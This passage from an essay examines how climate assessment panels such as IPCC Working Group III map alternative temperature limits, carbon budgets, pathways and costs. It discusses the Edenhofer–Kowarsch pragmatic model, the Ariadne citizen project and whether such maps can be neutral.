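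In their conference slides *Cartography of policy paths*, Edenhofer, Kowarsch and Flachsland (2014) say that governments welcomed Working Group III's analysis of future pathways but resisted its study of past policies and of countries' past emissions. If that continues, panels will have plenty of predictions about policy and few results to check them against. The slides illustrate the state of knowledge with a world map by Ptolemy, printed in 1482, and the next level of policy analysis with Mercator's map of 1569. Edenhofer also told UFZ (2014), the newsletter of a German environmental research centre, that scientists must learn to draw maps of policy options and politicians must learn to read them.

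### Whether the argument needs Dewey

One can reach almost the same conclusion without Dewey's philosophy. People want several things, and they seldom know in advance how much of one they must give up to get another. Researchers can find out, and anyone who learns that a goal requires giving up more than expected may sensibly lower it. Because people weigh these sacrifices differently, a panel that wants to be useful to all of them has to show several goals and the consequences of each. This argument does not depend on a theory of truth, and it holds even if facts and values can be fully separated.

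Weber could have accepted most of it, since his 1904 essay already let researchers tell people what they would sacrifice by pursuing an end. The decisionist model that Edenhofer and Kowarsch attack is therefore narrower than what Weber proposed. They also do not insist on pragmatism, saying that some elements of their model "seem robust" and are not exclusive to pragmatists.

Dewey adds that people should ask whether the means of reaching a goal would undermine their reasons for having it. Someone may want to stay below 2°C to keep the Earth's natural systems working. If the only affordable way to do that is to clear forests on a huge scale, the policy could damage those systems. A panel can then report that the means conflict with the reason for the goal, as well as the high cost. It only needs to ask people why they want the goal, and does not have to decide that Dewey was right.

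Dewey's philosophy matters more as a reply to scholars who regard science as just one more "tribe" with its own customs and opinions. If they are right, there is little reason to have assessment panels. Dewey answers that some hypotheses keep working when people act on them, whatever values went into them. But even a panel whose experts disagree about philosophy can give a more ordinary answer, by stating its value judgements and showing how the results change under different ones.

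### Why show alternatives

If researchers can judge goals rationally by their consequences, as Dewey's approach implies, why should they not find the best pathway and recommend it? Edenhofer and Kowarsch raise this objection themselves, on behalf of the technocratic model, and give three answers.

Supporters of the mapmaker role say, correctly, that nobody can identify the best pathway without first exploring the others. This explains why researchers should study alternatives but not why they should publish them, because a panel could compare ten pathways in private and announce only the winner.

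They also argue that large environmental problems are too uncertain and complex for anyone to identify the best pathway objectively. This is a better reason to publish several pathways, but it would not be persuasive on a narrow question where the evidence is good.

Their remaining answer is political. If a panel publishes several workable pathways, a politician can no longer claim that science leaves no choice or use scientific disagreement as an excuse. This reason does not depend on how much researchers know. It is also close to what Weber wanted, since it leaves lay people with a decision to make.

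A fourth reason, given elsewhere in the paper, is that knowing a policy's side effects does not settle how to weigh them against its benefits. Edenhofer and Kowarsch write that an acceptable compromise requires a "social welfare function" (a rule for adding up gains and losses to different people) and fair democratic procedures. For a panel, this is the strongest reason, because better research cannot remove it.

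A panel still has to decide which pathways to show, since it cannot study them all. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want politicians and other affected groups to help choose the pathways, which should reflect the main rival standpoints. On climate, these include rapid growth with little climate policy, "green" growth and deliberate reduction of economic activity. This helps, but someone must choose the groups. In the earlier version of the paper, they concede that researchers do not yet know how best to involve people in global assessments, where the number of affected groups is huge.

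They also acknowledge that the work is laborious. Many researchers prefer questions that suit their methods, and journal articles count far more than assessments in academic careers. Some scientists dislike the exercise because it would force them to face their own prejudices, for example about nuclear power.

### When revisiting a goal becomes advice

The model asks a panel to help people reconsider their goals. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that the panel can do this without giving advice, because it only describes the consequences. Citizens and politicians do the reconsidering in a debate after the panel publishes its report, and only the politicians negotiate a compromise.

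The reply works as long as the panel keeps to what it has measured or estimated. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that people may have to abandon a goal if even the best means have "severe" side effects, and "severe", like "safe", already contains a judgement. In their German chapter, for example, they describe the dangers of bioenergy, then say that these risks are largely reversible and that wise policy can control them, whereas the effects of climate change are irreversible. Whether a risk is reversible is a factual question, but they make the comparison in defence of ambitious climate policy, and many readers will take it as an argument for accepting bioenergy. They were writing for themselves and were free to argue for a policy, but a panel that wanted to stay with mapping would give the evidence on reversibility for each pathway and stop there.

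They also discuss the opposite worry, that science without recommendations would become "toothless" and get lost in if-then statements while opinionated scientists dominated the public debate. Their answer is partly a hope that people will find it easier to settle disputes about concrete pathways than about abstract ideals such as economic freedom or environmental protection. Opponents may even discover that they support the same measure for different reasons. They admit that in many cases the conflict will remain, and the map can then only clarify what it is about.

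### Ariadne

German researchers have tried to take this approach to national energy policy. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funds their project, Ariadne, and 26 institutions took part in its first phase, from 2020 to 2023. Its citizen programme explicitly used the pragmatic-enlightened model, and Kowarsch was closely involved.

Blum, Treichel-Grass and Kowarsch (2024), in *Der Lernprozess mit Bürgerinnen und Bürgern an der Schnittstelle Wissenschaft-Politik-Gesellschaft*, describe a process involving 177 randomly selected citizens. In nine online groups, citizens first discussed what mattered to them in the shift to clean transport and electricity. Researchers then drew up four pathways for transport and two possible "worlds" for electricity, and about 50 people discussed each set at a conference. In the last phase, citizens examined the effects of the options they had preferred,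 developed them further, and took their main messages to a meeting with people from politics, business and civil society. The organisers wanted to learn which pathways people found acceptable after informed discussion, and why they rejected the others, rather than to reach a consensus or hold a vote.

Random selection did not produce a complete cross-section of opinion. For the first groups, the organisers drew 600 names in each of ten towns. Only 141 people, a little over 2%, said they were interested, and 88 took part. The team found it hard to recruit people who were sceptical of climate policy, whose views a map of rival pathways particularly needs. Some researchers were unsure what each phase was for or did not feel responsible for it, and the pandemic meant that groups had to meet online or wear masks. Still, most citizens were satisfied and wanted to take part in similar projects again,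 and researchers became better at explaining their work and questioning their own assumptions. Blum and colleagues drew on 31 surveys and 81 interviews, but their own team coordinated the programme they were studying.

The citizens also had no part in the modelling behind Ariadne's main scenarios. These showed several routes to one goal, climate neutrality by 2045, so they could not alone show what a looser or stricter goal would require. On this point Ariadne was closer to the decisionist model than to its own.

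One of the project's studies shows how easily a map can end in a recommendation. As Ariadne's *Climate policy in check* explains, the researchers concluded that Germany's existing policies on cars were unlikely to meet the 2030 climate target. They then compared three alternatives: a high and rising carbon price on petrol and diesel; bonuses for clean cars and charges for dirty ones, with a quota for electric car sales; and a mix that began with the bonuses and charges and raised the carbon price strongly later. Their criteria were climate effect, cost-effectiveness, the burden on public budgets, the distribution of costs, political feasibility and governance. The Hertie School, the Berlin university where several of the researchers worked, says the approach enables discussion of alternative pathways. But the researchers also called the mix the most promising. That verdict depends on the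 weight given to each criterion, just as an economist's best limit depends on the discount rate. A reader who cared mostly about public budgets might rank the options differently.

Ariadne's results did reach politicians. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate action, yes* describes an event at the end of a three-year citizen deliberation in the project, where members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, assessed the proposed measures and discussed which insights they would take into future climate policy. Their participation is evidence of interest, but not of any change in their decisions.

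## How climate panels work out what each temperature limit requires and costs

Nobody controls temperature directly, so to fill in one entry of a climate map, researchers have to work out which measures would meet a temperature limit and what they would cost. Working Group III did this for the Fifth Assessment Report in 2014 and again for the Sixth in 2022. Each time, modelling teams around the world had calculated more than a thousand possible courses for energy, farming and industry over the rest of the century. The group collected and checked the results, then sorted them by their effect on the climate.

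### From a temperature to a carbon budget

Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they warm the planet and how long they last, so researchers need a common unit to compare a coal plant with a cattle farm. They convert each gas into tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over a set period. The IPCC uses 100 years, over which a tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of CO₂. Over 20 years it counts as about 80, because methane traps most of its heat soon after release. Choosing the period is therefore a judgement, and the IPCC accepts that the best choice depends on the purpose of the analysis.

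Carbon dioxide needs separate treatment because the warming it causes lasts for centuries. The peak temperature depends mostly on the total amount people have ever emitted, regardless of when, and the warming is close to proportional to that total. The IPCC estimates that people emitted about 2,400 billion tonnes of CO₂ between 1850 and 2019, and that the world was 1.09°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900. According to Hallegatte, Rogelj and colleagues in *Mapping the climate change challenge*, other gases and pollutants had added almost nothing on balance, since some warm the planet and others cool it. Dividing 1.09 by 2,400 therefore gives about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂.

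This makes it possible to turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount of CO₂ that people can still emit before they have to stop adding to the total:

remaining budget = (peak temperature − warming so far − further warming from other gases) ÷ 0.45°C × 1,000 billion tonnes

If other gases add another 0.2°C, a round figure for illustration, and warming is to peak at 1.7°C, the budget is (1.7 − 1.09 − 0.2) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 900 billion tonnes. In the sixth report's scenarios for staying below 2°C, warming peaks at about 1.7°C, and median cumulative emissions are 890 billion tonnes between 2020 and the year when net CO₂ emissions reach zero.

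The example uses 1.7°C because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond, so a world that aims for a peak of exactly 2°C has only an even chance of staying below it. Hallegatte and colleagues put the total budget for 2°C since 1870 at 3,140 billion tonnes for a 50% chance, 2,800 billion for 67% and 2,670 billion for 84%. Moving from an even chance to two in three therefore cuts the budget by 340 billion tonnes, more than eight years of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes a year. The paper adds that even these odds are very low by the standards of flood protection or industrial safety. So 2°C is not a complete candidate limit until someone attaches a probability to it.

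Two findings from the carbon budget don't depend on costs. Because the budget is finite, the world must eventually reach net zero CO₂ emissions whatever temperature limit it chooses. And if owners run the world's existing fossil-fuel plants as they have in the past, without capturing the carbon, those plants will emit about 660 billion tonnes of CO₂ over their remaining lives, which is more than the 510 billion or so that the sixth report's 1.5°C scenarios allow from all sources.

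Hallegatte and colleagues also describe a chart that combined the work of all three working groups for the fifth report. It starts with the "burning embers" and connects each amount of warming to a total of CO₂, and each total to the cuts in annual emissions by 2050 and 2100. A government can also read the chart in reverse, from a planned cut to the risks that would remain. The range can be very wide, with halving emissions by 2050 corresponding to between 0.8 and 2.7°C of warming, depending on how the climate responds and what else people emit. The chart was also little help in choosing between 1.5°C and 2°C, because teams had published too few scenarios for the lower limit.

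### Running a model backwards

Researchers use an integrated assessment model to work out which measures, such as closing power stations, would keep emissions within a carbon budget and what they would cost. This computer model joins the economy, energy, land use and climate. It can run forwards, from a set of policies to the resulting emissions. To map a limit, a team runs it backwards by fixing the budget, or the concentration of greenhouse gases in 2100, and having the model search for the cheapest combination of measures that stays within it. According to the fifth report's description, reproduced by GreenFacts, the models approximate solutions that minimise total economic cost unless a team specifically constrains them to do otherwise.

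A miniature version, with invented numbers, has only four measures:

| Measure | Largest possible cut per year | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Replace coal with wind and solar power | 12 billion tonnes | $20 |
| Restore forests | 5 billion tonnes | $40 |
| Capture carbon at factories and store it underground | 10 billion tonnes | $90 |
| Remove CO₂ from the air with machines | 10 billion tonnes | $250 |

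If the goal requires a cut of 20 billion tonnes, the cheapest solution uses all the wind and solar power, all the forests and 3 billion tonnes of carbon capture, at $710 billion a year. If carbon capture doesn't work, machines have to remove the last 3 billion tonnes and the cost rises 68%, to $1,190 billion. A looser goal of 15 billion tonnes doesn't need carbon capture, so its cost stays the same. For a stricter goal of 30 billion tonnes, the model has no solution without carbon capture, because the other three measures add up to only 27 billion.

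Real models do this for many regions and every decade of the century, with far more measures, some of which become cheaper as people use them. They also discount later costs, so a higher discount rate makes postponing the effort look more attractive. The results depend on what the team assumes about population, economic growth and technology. Across the sixth report's scenarios, the world has between 8.5 and 9.7 billion people in 2050, and its economy grows by 2.5 to 3.5% a year until then. Under less favourable assumptions, such as slow technical progress, fast population growth and little cooperation between countries, some models produce no pathway that limits warming to 2°C.

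Teams can also rule out the cheapest route to see what the alternative would require. In one set of scenarios for 2°C, governments start cutting emissions immediately, and median emissions fall from 55 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent in 2019 to 40 billion in 2030 and 29 billion in 2040. In another set, until 2030 governments do only what they had pledged before the UN climate conference of late 2021, and then they step up their efforts. Median emissions are still 52 billion tonnes in 2030 but have to reach the same 29 billion by 2040, so governments would have to cut 23 billion tonnes in ten years instead of 11 billion.

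The cheapest way to meet a temperature limit is rarely the only way. For the sixth report, the IPCC selected a few "illustrative" pathways that reach low temperatures by different means. One relies mostly on renewable energy, one on removing large amounts of CO₂ from the air, and one on people needing less energy through greater efficiency and changed habits. Others start gradually, or involve a broader shift towards sustainable development, including less inequality. The selection gives readers several routes as well as several limits, although the IPCC says it does not cover every possibility.

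### From single scenarios to a table

Each run of a model produces one scenario. Teams publish their scenarios in journals and upload them to a shared database. *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, 2022) records that teams submitted 2,266 scenarios in 22 months for the sixth report. The IPCC took what the teams had chosen to run instead of designing the collection itself, a practice some critics dispute. It then checked the scenarios and kept the 1,202 that contained enough information to estimate their warming.

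The panel ran all 1,202 scenarios through the same simple climate models, called emulators, instead of relying on each team's own estimate of the warming. Other researchers had calibrated the emulators to Working Group I's findings. An emulator calculates the warming from each scenario's emissions many times, varying how strongly the climate responds, which gives a probability of staying below each temperature. The panel used these probabilities to sort the scenarios into eight categories that do not overlap, so a scenario that keeps warming to 1.5°C is not counted again under 2°C.

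The category names can mislead. Scenarios in the category "limit warming to 1.5°C (>50%) with no or limited overshoot" are more likely than not to be below 1.5°C in 2100, but they may exceed it by about 0.1°C for several decades before then. Their median peak is 1.6°C, and their median chance of never passing 1.5°C is only 38%.

For each category, the panel reports the median across scenarios and usually the range covering the middle 90% of them.

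### Why a range across scenarios is not a probability

A range such as "13–45%" describes the spread of the scenarios that teams chose to run. Unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, it isn't based on a random sample. Teams run whatever interests them and their funders, and some run many more scenarios than others. Riahi, Clarke and colleagues list 1,256 scenarios from the sixth report's collection in *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*. Two families of models, REMIND and MESSAGE, produced 565 of them, or 45%. If either team had uploaded another hundred slight variations on one scenario, the medians would have moved without anyone learning anything new about the world. Hallegatte and colleagues therefore warn that the literature may be neither representative nor complete, and that its ranges have no statistical meaning.

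Part of each range also reflects choices that people have yet to make, which makes it different from the uncertainty in a weather forecast. In the 1.5°C scenarios, the world's use of natural gas in 2050 lies anywhere between 30% above its 2019 level and 85% below it. Within a given category, scenarios that burn more oil and gas also tend to capture and store more carbon. Riahi and colleagues point out that a reader therefore cannot pick the convenient end of each range, such as plenty of gas and hardly any carbon capture, because there may be no scenario that has both.

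The percentage in a label such as "2°C (>67%)" is the probability that a given course of emissions would keep warming within that limit. It reflects uncertainty about how the climate would respond, not about whether governments will follow that course.

Failed runs make the ranges even harder to interpret. A model that finds no route to a limit produces no cost estimate, so the median cost comes only from the models that succeeded. The median may look moderate for a very strict limit because it leaves out the models that had the most difficulty. A careful panel therefore reports how many models failed along with the costs from the rest.

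### What the Fifth Assessment Report found about costs

The fifth report sorted its scenarios by the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air in 2100, measured in parts per million (ppm) of CO₂-equivalent. A concentration of about 450 ppm best matched a 67–84% chance of staying below 2°C.

Modellers measured the cost of each scenario as the consumption lost compared with a baseline in which governments adopt no new climate policy. Consumption is the part of the economy's output that people use instead of investing. Brigitte Knopf, a PIK researcher who helped write the report, quotes the results for about 450 ppm in *Mitigation of Climate Change* (2014).

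| Year | Loss of consumption, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.7% | 1–4% |
| 2050 | 3.4% | 2–6% |
| 2100 | 4.8% | 3–11% |

These losses are relative to consumption in a much richer future, not today's consumption. In the baselines, consumption grows by 300% to more than 900% over the century. If it grew by 300%, from 100 to 400, a 4.8% loss would leave it at about 381.

The report also expressed the cost as a reduction in annual growth, with a median of 0.06 percentage points. Knopf explains that an economy growing at 2% a year would grow at 1.94% instead. Over 90 years the difference adds up to a loss of about 5%, so the 0.06 and 4.8 figures describe the same cost, although 0.06 sounds much smaller. According to Knopf, Edenhofer said that it "does not cost the world to save the planet". He was judging the cost to be affordable, and that judgment is not in the table.

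The figures in the table assume that all countries begin cutting emissions immediately, that they all put the same price on carbon, and that the key technologies work. The report also covered cases where these assumptions fail, for instance if the world gives up nuclear power or if wind and solar power stay more expensive than expected. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for the fifth report says that the cost can rise substantially when a technology is missing, depending on the technology. Delay also raises the cost in the medium and long term.

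Carbon capture mattered especially, as did bioenergy. Combining the two can remove CO₂ from the air, because plants absorb it as they grow and the power station that burns them captures it and stores it underground. If these technologies were limited, or if governments waited too long, many models could not reach 450 ppm. Knopf notes the report's caution that carbon capture was not yet available on a large scale. For a reader who doubts that it ever will be, the relevant results are those without carbon capture, not the 4.8%. One of the main uses of a map with explicit assumptions is that people who disagree about a technology can each find the entry that fits their expectations.

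### What the cost figures leave out

The consumption losses in the fifth report and the figures for GDP (the total output of an economy) in the sixth do not include the benefit of a cooler climate. In a comment beneath Knopf's article, Bob Brecha describes two kinds of models. One kind, which includes DICE and FUND, estimates both the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it, and can look for the limit that best balances the two. The other kind starts with a limit that someone else has chosen and looks for the cheapest way to meet it, so it needs no estimate of damage. The IPCC's cost figures come mainly from models of the second kind, which suit a panel that is not allowed to choose the limit.

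A footnote in the fifth report explains that the cost of staying below 2°C should be compared with the damage the limit prevents, not with the damage that still occurs at 2°C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unlimited warming would cost the world 10% of its income, warming of 2°C would cost it 3%, and staying below 2°C would cost 2%. The limit would then prevent damage worth 7% of income at a cost of 2%. Comparing 2% with 3% would greatly understate the benefit.

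The sixth report did make a limited comparison. Most of the studies it assessed find that the global economic benefit of holding warming to 2°C exceeds the cost, unless the damage is towards the low end of the estimates or researchers discount future damage at a high rate. The IPCC has medium confidence in this finding and says the evidence is too limited for a similarly robust conclusion about 1.5°C.

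The cost figures also mostly leave out side effects, including benefits such as cleaner air and harms such as higher food prices. They are global totals that hide large differences between countries, so a global loss of 2% can include much heavier losses in some places. Countries that export fossil fuels would tend to bear relatively high costs, because they could sell less of their coal and oil. Most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about whether such differences are fair.

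### The Sixth Assessment Report's categories

The sixth report replaced concentrations with temperatures, which the Paris Agreement also uses. The table below gives the number of scenarios in each category, the cut in greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2030, and the loss of world GDP in 2050. The loss is relative to scenarios in which governments continue the policies they had in place at the end of 2020. The bracketed ranges for emission cuts cover the middle 90% of scenarios, and the GDP ranges cover the middle half.

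| Warming outcome | Scenarios | Emission cut by 2030 | GDP loss in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C (>50%), no or limited overshoot | 97 | 43% (34–60%) | 2.6–4.2% |
| Back to 1.5°C (>50%) after a high overshoot | 133 | 23% (0–44%) | 1.6–2.8% |
| 2°C (>67%), immediate action | 204 | 27% (13–45%) | 1.3–2.7% |
| 2°C (>67%), 2021 pledges until 2030 | 97 | 5% (0–14%) | no estimate |
| 2°C (>50%) | 159 | 10% (0–27%) | 0.8–2.1% |
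| 2.5°C (>50%) | 212 | 6% (1% rise to 18% cut) | 0.5–1.2% |
| 3°C (>50%) | 97 | 2% (10% rise to 11% cut) | no estimate |
| 4°C (>50%) | 164 | 11% rise (18% rise to 3% cut) | no estimate |
| Above 4°C (≥50%) | 29 | 20% rise (17–34% rise) | no estimate |

Ten more scenarios limit warming to 2°C but fit neither of the two versions in the table, which brings the total to 1,202.

Someone who reads out a row of this table usually leaves out most of its conditions. With them, the row for 2°C with immediate action would go something like this:

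In the scenarios collected by the IPCC that give a better than 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C throughout the century, median emissions are 27% lower in 2030 than in 2019, and nine out of ten scenarios have cuts of between 13 and 45%. World GDP in 2050 is typically 1.3 to 2.7% smaller than it would be under the policies of 2020, without counting the climate damage avoided, the savings on adaptation or most side effects. These figures assume that governments begin coordinated action worldwide by 2025 at the latest and cut emissions wherever it is cheapest, that population and the economy grow within the ranges modellers expect, that technologies develop as the models assume, and that the climate responds as Working Group I estimates.

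The condition about cutting emissions where it is cheapest comes from *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, a chapter of the IPCC's full report, which describes these scenarios as cost-effective. The population and growth ranges cover the whole collection of scenarios, not just this row. Even the long version does not imply that a 27% cut is necessary.

The two columns of results also come from different groups of scenarios. Only 311 scenarios, about a quarter of the collection, both report effects on GDP and fit into a temperature category. The IPCC adds that the models behind these 311 do not represent the full variety of economic models, and that other models give higher costs, lower costs or even gains.

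World GDP at least doubles between 2020 and 2050 in every scenario the IPCC assessed, so the economy still grows with all the losses, but more slowly. If it would otherwise double from 100 to 200, a 2% loss would leave it at 196 in 2050, and at the same growth rate it would reach 200 about ten months later.

Scenarios that return to 1.5°C after a high overshoot show a smaller loss in 2050 than those that avoid one (1.6–2.8% against 2.6–4.2%), but they leave more of the work until later. In the median, they have to remove about 360 billion tonnes more CO₂ than they emit between reaching net zero and 2100, against about 220 billion for the others. The 2050 figures leave out the cost of that removal and the damage from several decades of higher temperatures. The year in which a panel measures the cost can therefore favour one limit over another, much as the discount rate can.

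The report also estimates costs without relying on integrated assessment models. It uses about 175 studies of particular sectors to add up the measures that would cost $100 or less per tonne of CO₂-equivalent. Together these could halve global emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, and more than half of that potential would cost less than $20 a tonne. This supports the models' general finding that large cuts are affordable, but it does not show that the cuts are easy to make, because the report estimates each measure independently and leaves out obstacles other than cost.

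One condition in the 2°C row was coordinated action by 2025 at the latest. That deadline has passed, and coal use instead rose by almost a quarter between 2015 and 2025. Governments can no longer follow the routes behind that row, so the next report needs new ones.

### Scenarios for the Seventh Assessment Report

The Seventh Assessment Report is still in preparation. The largest collection of scenarios available to its authors is the Scenario Compass Initiative's, which combines the sixth report's scenarios with those of more recent projects. Teams had a fixed period to submit scenarios for the sixth report, but Scenario Compass accepts them continuously and plans to publish a screened selection every year. Keywan Riahi, who studies emissions scenarios at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, described it to a UN climate meeting as a "live" framework of benchmarks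 (*1.5°C Overshoot Pathways in the context of the Paris Agreement*, 2026). The research community runs the project, so the IPCC's authors can choose whether to use it.

The screening is much stricter than before. Riahi and colleagues compared 1,595 scenarios with what had happened by 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025, and usually allowed differences of up to 25%. Only 347 passed. Some had not reported enough data, but 966 failed on coal use in 2025, probably in most cases because the model showed coal use already falling while it was still rising in reality. Nuclear energy figures were too far off in 698 scenarios, many of which also failed on coal.

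The screening also changes the mix of models. Only 8 of the 268 MESSAGE scenarios in the sixth report's collection passed, while all 45 from another model, TIAM-ECN, did. Any change in the medians therefore partly reflects the different mix. The tolerance is not settled either. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, the modellers' association, has published screening criteria that allow a deviation of only 20% for CO₂ from energy and industry (IAMC).

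The team then asked whether the remaining scenarios were plausible and sustainable. Some tests depend on construction times. A nuclear power station takes at least five years to plan and build, so one that nobody has announced by 2025 will not be running in 2030. Other tests, such as those for bioenergy, require more judgement. Riahi and colleagues regard more than 245 exajoules of bioenergy a year as a major concern and more than 100 as a medium one. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and the world used about 440 exajoules of energy in its final form in 2025.) Of the scenarios they collected, 256 exceed the higher figure and 1,278 exceed the lower one. The studies they cite give different limits, and one reports high risks above 120 exajoules. The team's choice of limit can therefore add or remove much of the map.

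After all the tests, 162 scenarios remained. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* puts the lowest peak warming that recent literature still supports at about 1.7°C. Holding warming to that peak would require emissions about 60% below the 2019 level by 2035 and 90% below by 2050. Warming could then return to 1.5°C this century, but the paper concludes that staying within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot is no longer feasible.

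The percentages match a category that contains only three scenarios. Two more scenarios peak below 1.7°C but do not return to 1.5°C by 2100. The median of three scenarios is the middle one, so a single new study could move it. The conclusion about 1.5°C holds only for the models in the collection and the limits the team set on technologies. The sixth report had 97 scenarios in its 1.5°C category. The new collection also includes more recent projects, but only five of the scenarios that passed the comparison with recent data belong to that category.

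Scenario Compass has also redrawn the categories. They now depend mainly on a scenario's peak temperature, and then on whether the world is still warming between 2090 and 2100, because further warming may move the scenario into a higher category in the next century. The change matters most for scenarios that return to 1.5°C after a high overshoot. The sixth report put them all in one category, but the new scheme separates those that peak below 1.7°C from those that come closer to 2°C, so a government that wants to avoid passing a dangerous threshold even briefly can tell them apart.

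Most new scenarios still depend on a narrow set of stories about society, according to Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues (2026) in *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025*. The two most common describe a world that turns towards sustainability and one that carries on much as before. Some teams are trying to add goals beyond the lowest cost. The JustMIP project, for example, studies whether the world can give everyone a decent standard of living soon and still meet its temperature goal. Its first results, from one model, suggest that this is possible.

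Working Group I needs a different, much smaller set of scenarios, because full climate models take too long to run for hundreds of them. *Harmonized Emissions of the IAM ScenarioMIP projections for CMIP7*, released in April 2026, contains preliminary emissions data for its next set, which includes high, medium and low emissions. One Earth's *New paper proposes next generation Earth system modeling frameworks* describes an earlier proposal by Meinshausen and colleagues to define such scenarios by what governments do. One of their scenarios, "no further action", leads to 2.5–3°C of warming by 2100. In another, governments act late but forcefully, and warming peaks below 2°C before falling to just above 1.5°C.

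## Whether a map can be neutral

The IPCC's table of temperature limits could favour one limit over another even if every entry were accurate. Critics say this can happen through the options researchers include, the judgements they make while building the map, and the way they measure cost. In each case the issue is whether rival limits are compared on the same terms, which is the modest kind of neutrality a panel could promise.

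### Choosing the limits

Schattschneider's point about the power to define the alternatives applies to limits as well as routes. Whoever selects the limits to compare influences the decision, because the selection affects which ones look moderate and which look extreme.

Two maps drawn from the sixth report's figures illustrate the problem. Map A covers 1.5, 2 and 3.5°C, the three limits Edenhofer and Kowarsch gave as an example. Map B covers 2, 2.5 and 3°C.

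| Limit | Median change in emissions by 2030 | GDP loss in 2050 | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 43% cut | 2.6–4.2% | yes | no |
| 2°C | 27% cut | 1.3–2.7% | yes | yes |
| 2.5°C | 6% cut | 0.5–1.2% | no | yes |
| 3°C | 2% cut | no estimate | no | yes |
| 3.5°C (from the IPCC's 4°C category) | 11% rise | no estimate | yes | no |

Both maps have the same entry for 2°C. On Map A it is the middle option, and noticeably cheaper than the strictest one. On Map B it is the strictest option and costs more than twice as much as the next strictest. Market researchers have found that unsure buyers often pick the middle of three products, a pattern they call the compromise effect. Politicians and voters may choose temperature limits the same way.

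The maps also omit limits that matter to different governments. A low-lying island's government that wants a 1.5°C limit would find nothing about it on Map B, so it would have to argue for that limit without an official cost estimate. A government that finds 2°C too expensive would learn only about 3.5°C from Map A, and might conclude that there are no options in between.

A panel can deal with most of this by showing more limits. The sixth report's eight categories run from 1.5°C to more than 4°C, so it has neither gap. The panel can also set a rule for choosing limits before it has any results. For instance, it could include every limit that a government has formally proposed, evenly spaced steps between them, and the option of no limit. Including 4°C makes clear what happens if governments do little, which is what opponents of 4°C most need to show, though some people will complain that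 an entry makes it look respectable.

### Choosing the routes

Routes are harder to select than limits because there are far more routes. Many scenarios in the IPCC's collection rely on bioenergy with carbon capture to take CO₂ out of the air. In the sixth report's scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, this technology removes between 30 and 780 billion tonnes of CO₂ by 2100. The higher figure equals nearly twenty years of the world's current emissions, and nobody has run the technology at close to that scale.

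If people remove a tonne of carbon dioxide later, they don't have to cut it now. Routes with large removals therefore make a strict limit look cheaper, and this decade's cuts look smaller, than routes without them do. This can happen without modellers intending it, because a model that searches for the cheapest route will use cheap removal wherever it can unless the team caps it. Readers who distrust huge plantations of energy crops can find scenarios near the bottom of the range, but they have to look beyond the medians.

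Other routes are missing because the models cannot describe them well. *Policy mixes for sustainable development pathways* (Dombrowsky, Iacobuţă and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier criticism that past scenarios unrealistically used a single worldwide carbon price as their main policy, and represented innovation, politics and combinations of policies only to a limited extent. Governments also set product standards, ban things, build infrastructure and train workers. A carbon price is easy to include in a model that minimises cost because it is a number added to the price of fuel, but the effect of a training programme is much harder to calculate.

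The policies a model can represent affect the politics of the map. Dombrowsky and colleagues note that societies which rely strongly on markets tend to prefer economic instruments such as taxes, while top-down administrations prefer regulation. If a carbon price accounts for most of the emissions cuts on every route, readers who favour markets will find their preferred policy on the map and readers who favour regulation will not. Regulation would be missing because the model could not represent it, not because anyone had shown that it would fail to meet the limit.

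### Who takes part in the selection

Edenhofer and Kowarsch want governments and other affected groups to help choose routes that reflect rival standpoints, but say they lack the space to discuss how such participation should work or what its limits are. As an example, they mention a meeting that Working Group III held with stakeholders in Washington in August 2012, while preparing the fifth report.

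The finished report shows little sign that outsiders influenced how its authors saw the public. Thorstensen (2016), in *Agency and climate change*, searched it for the words "public", "stakeholder", "citizen" and "laypeople" and found 154 relevant mentions. About 40% presented these people as a barrier to cutting emissions, 25% presented them as a resource, and the rest did neither. Mentions of "the public" were the most likely to present people as a barrier. In one passage, the report's authors warn that public acceptance might hinder scenarios with widespread carbon capture.

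This is one researcher's reading of a report that itself summarises other people's work. It can be correct to report that many people oppose a technology, but calling their opposition a barrier treats the route as settled. If the opponents had helped choose the routes, they could have asked for one without carbon capture, and the panel could have told everyone what that route would cost.

Modellers have made some progress with rival standpoints. Dombrowsky and colleagues studied three new scenarios, each with its own story about society. In one, competitive markets and innovation drive sustainable growth. In another, people organise around their communities and consume less. In the third, strong governments manage shared global resources. Social scientists and modellers developed the scenarios together over several rounds. The team then examined how two large models, REMIND-MAgPIE and IMAGE,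 had turned the stories into policies. It found that the models combined policies to limit harmful side effects, but that the combinations were only partly worked out and not very credible as plans governments would carry out.

The three stories all combine ambitious climate action with the UN's development goals, but they differ in how to achieve them. None represents people who would accept more warming in return for faster growth or lower energy prices. Ariadne, which struggled to recruit sceptics of climate policy, had a similar gap. Participation so far seems to have widened the choice of routes more than the choice of limits.

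Participation can also reduce a panel's independence. Brown and Havstad, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, describe this as a necessary trade-off between authority and autonomy in a public institution such as science. A panel that wants its map to influence politics can hardly refuse outsiders any say over what goes on it. But governments will use that say for their own purposes, as they did in Berlin in 2014 when they cut parts of the summary.

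Because of the selection objection, a panel cannot claim that its map covers all the options. But the objection is a much weaker reason not to draw a map, because without one people would choose from whatever options companies and campaigners had publicised. A panel can reduce the problem by publishing its selection rule and a list of the routes it left out, and by saying whether it excluded each one because it was impossible, nobody had studied it, or no model could represent it.

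### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

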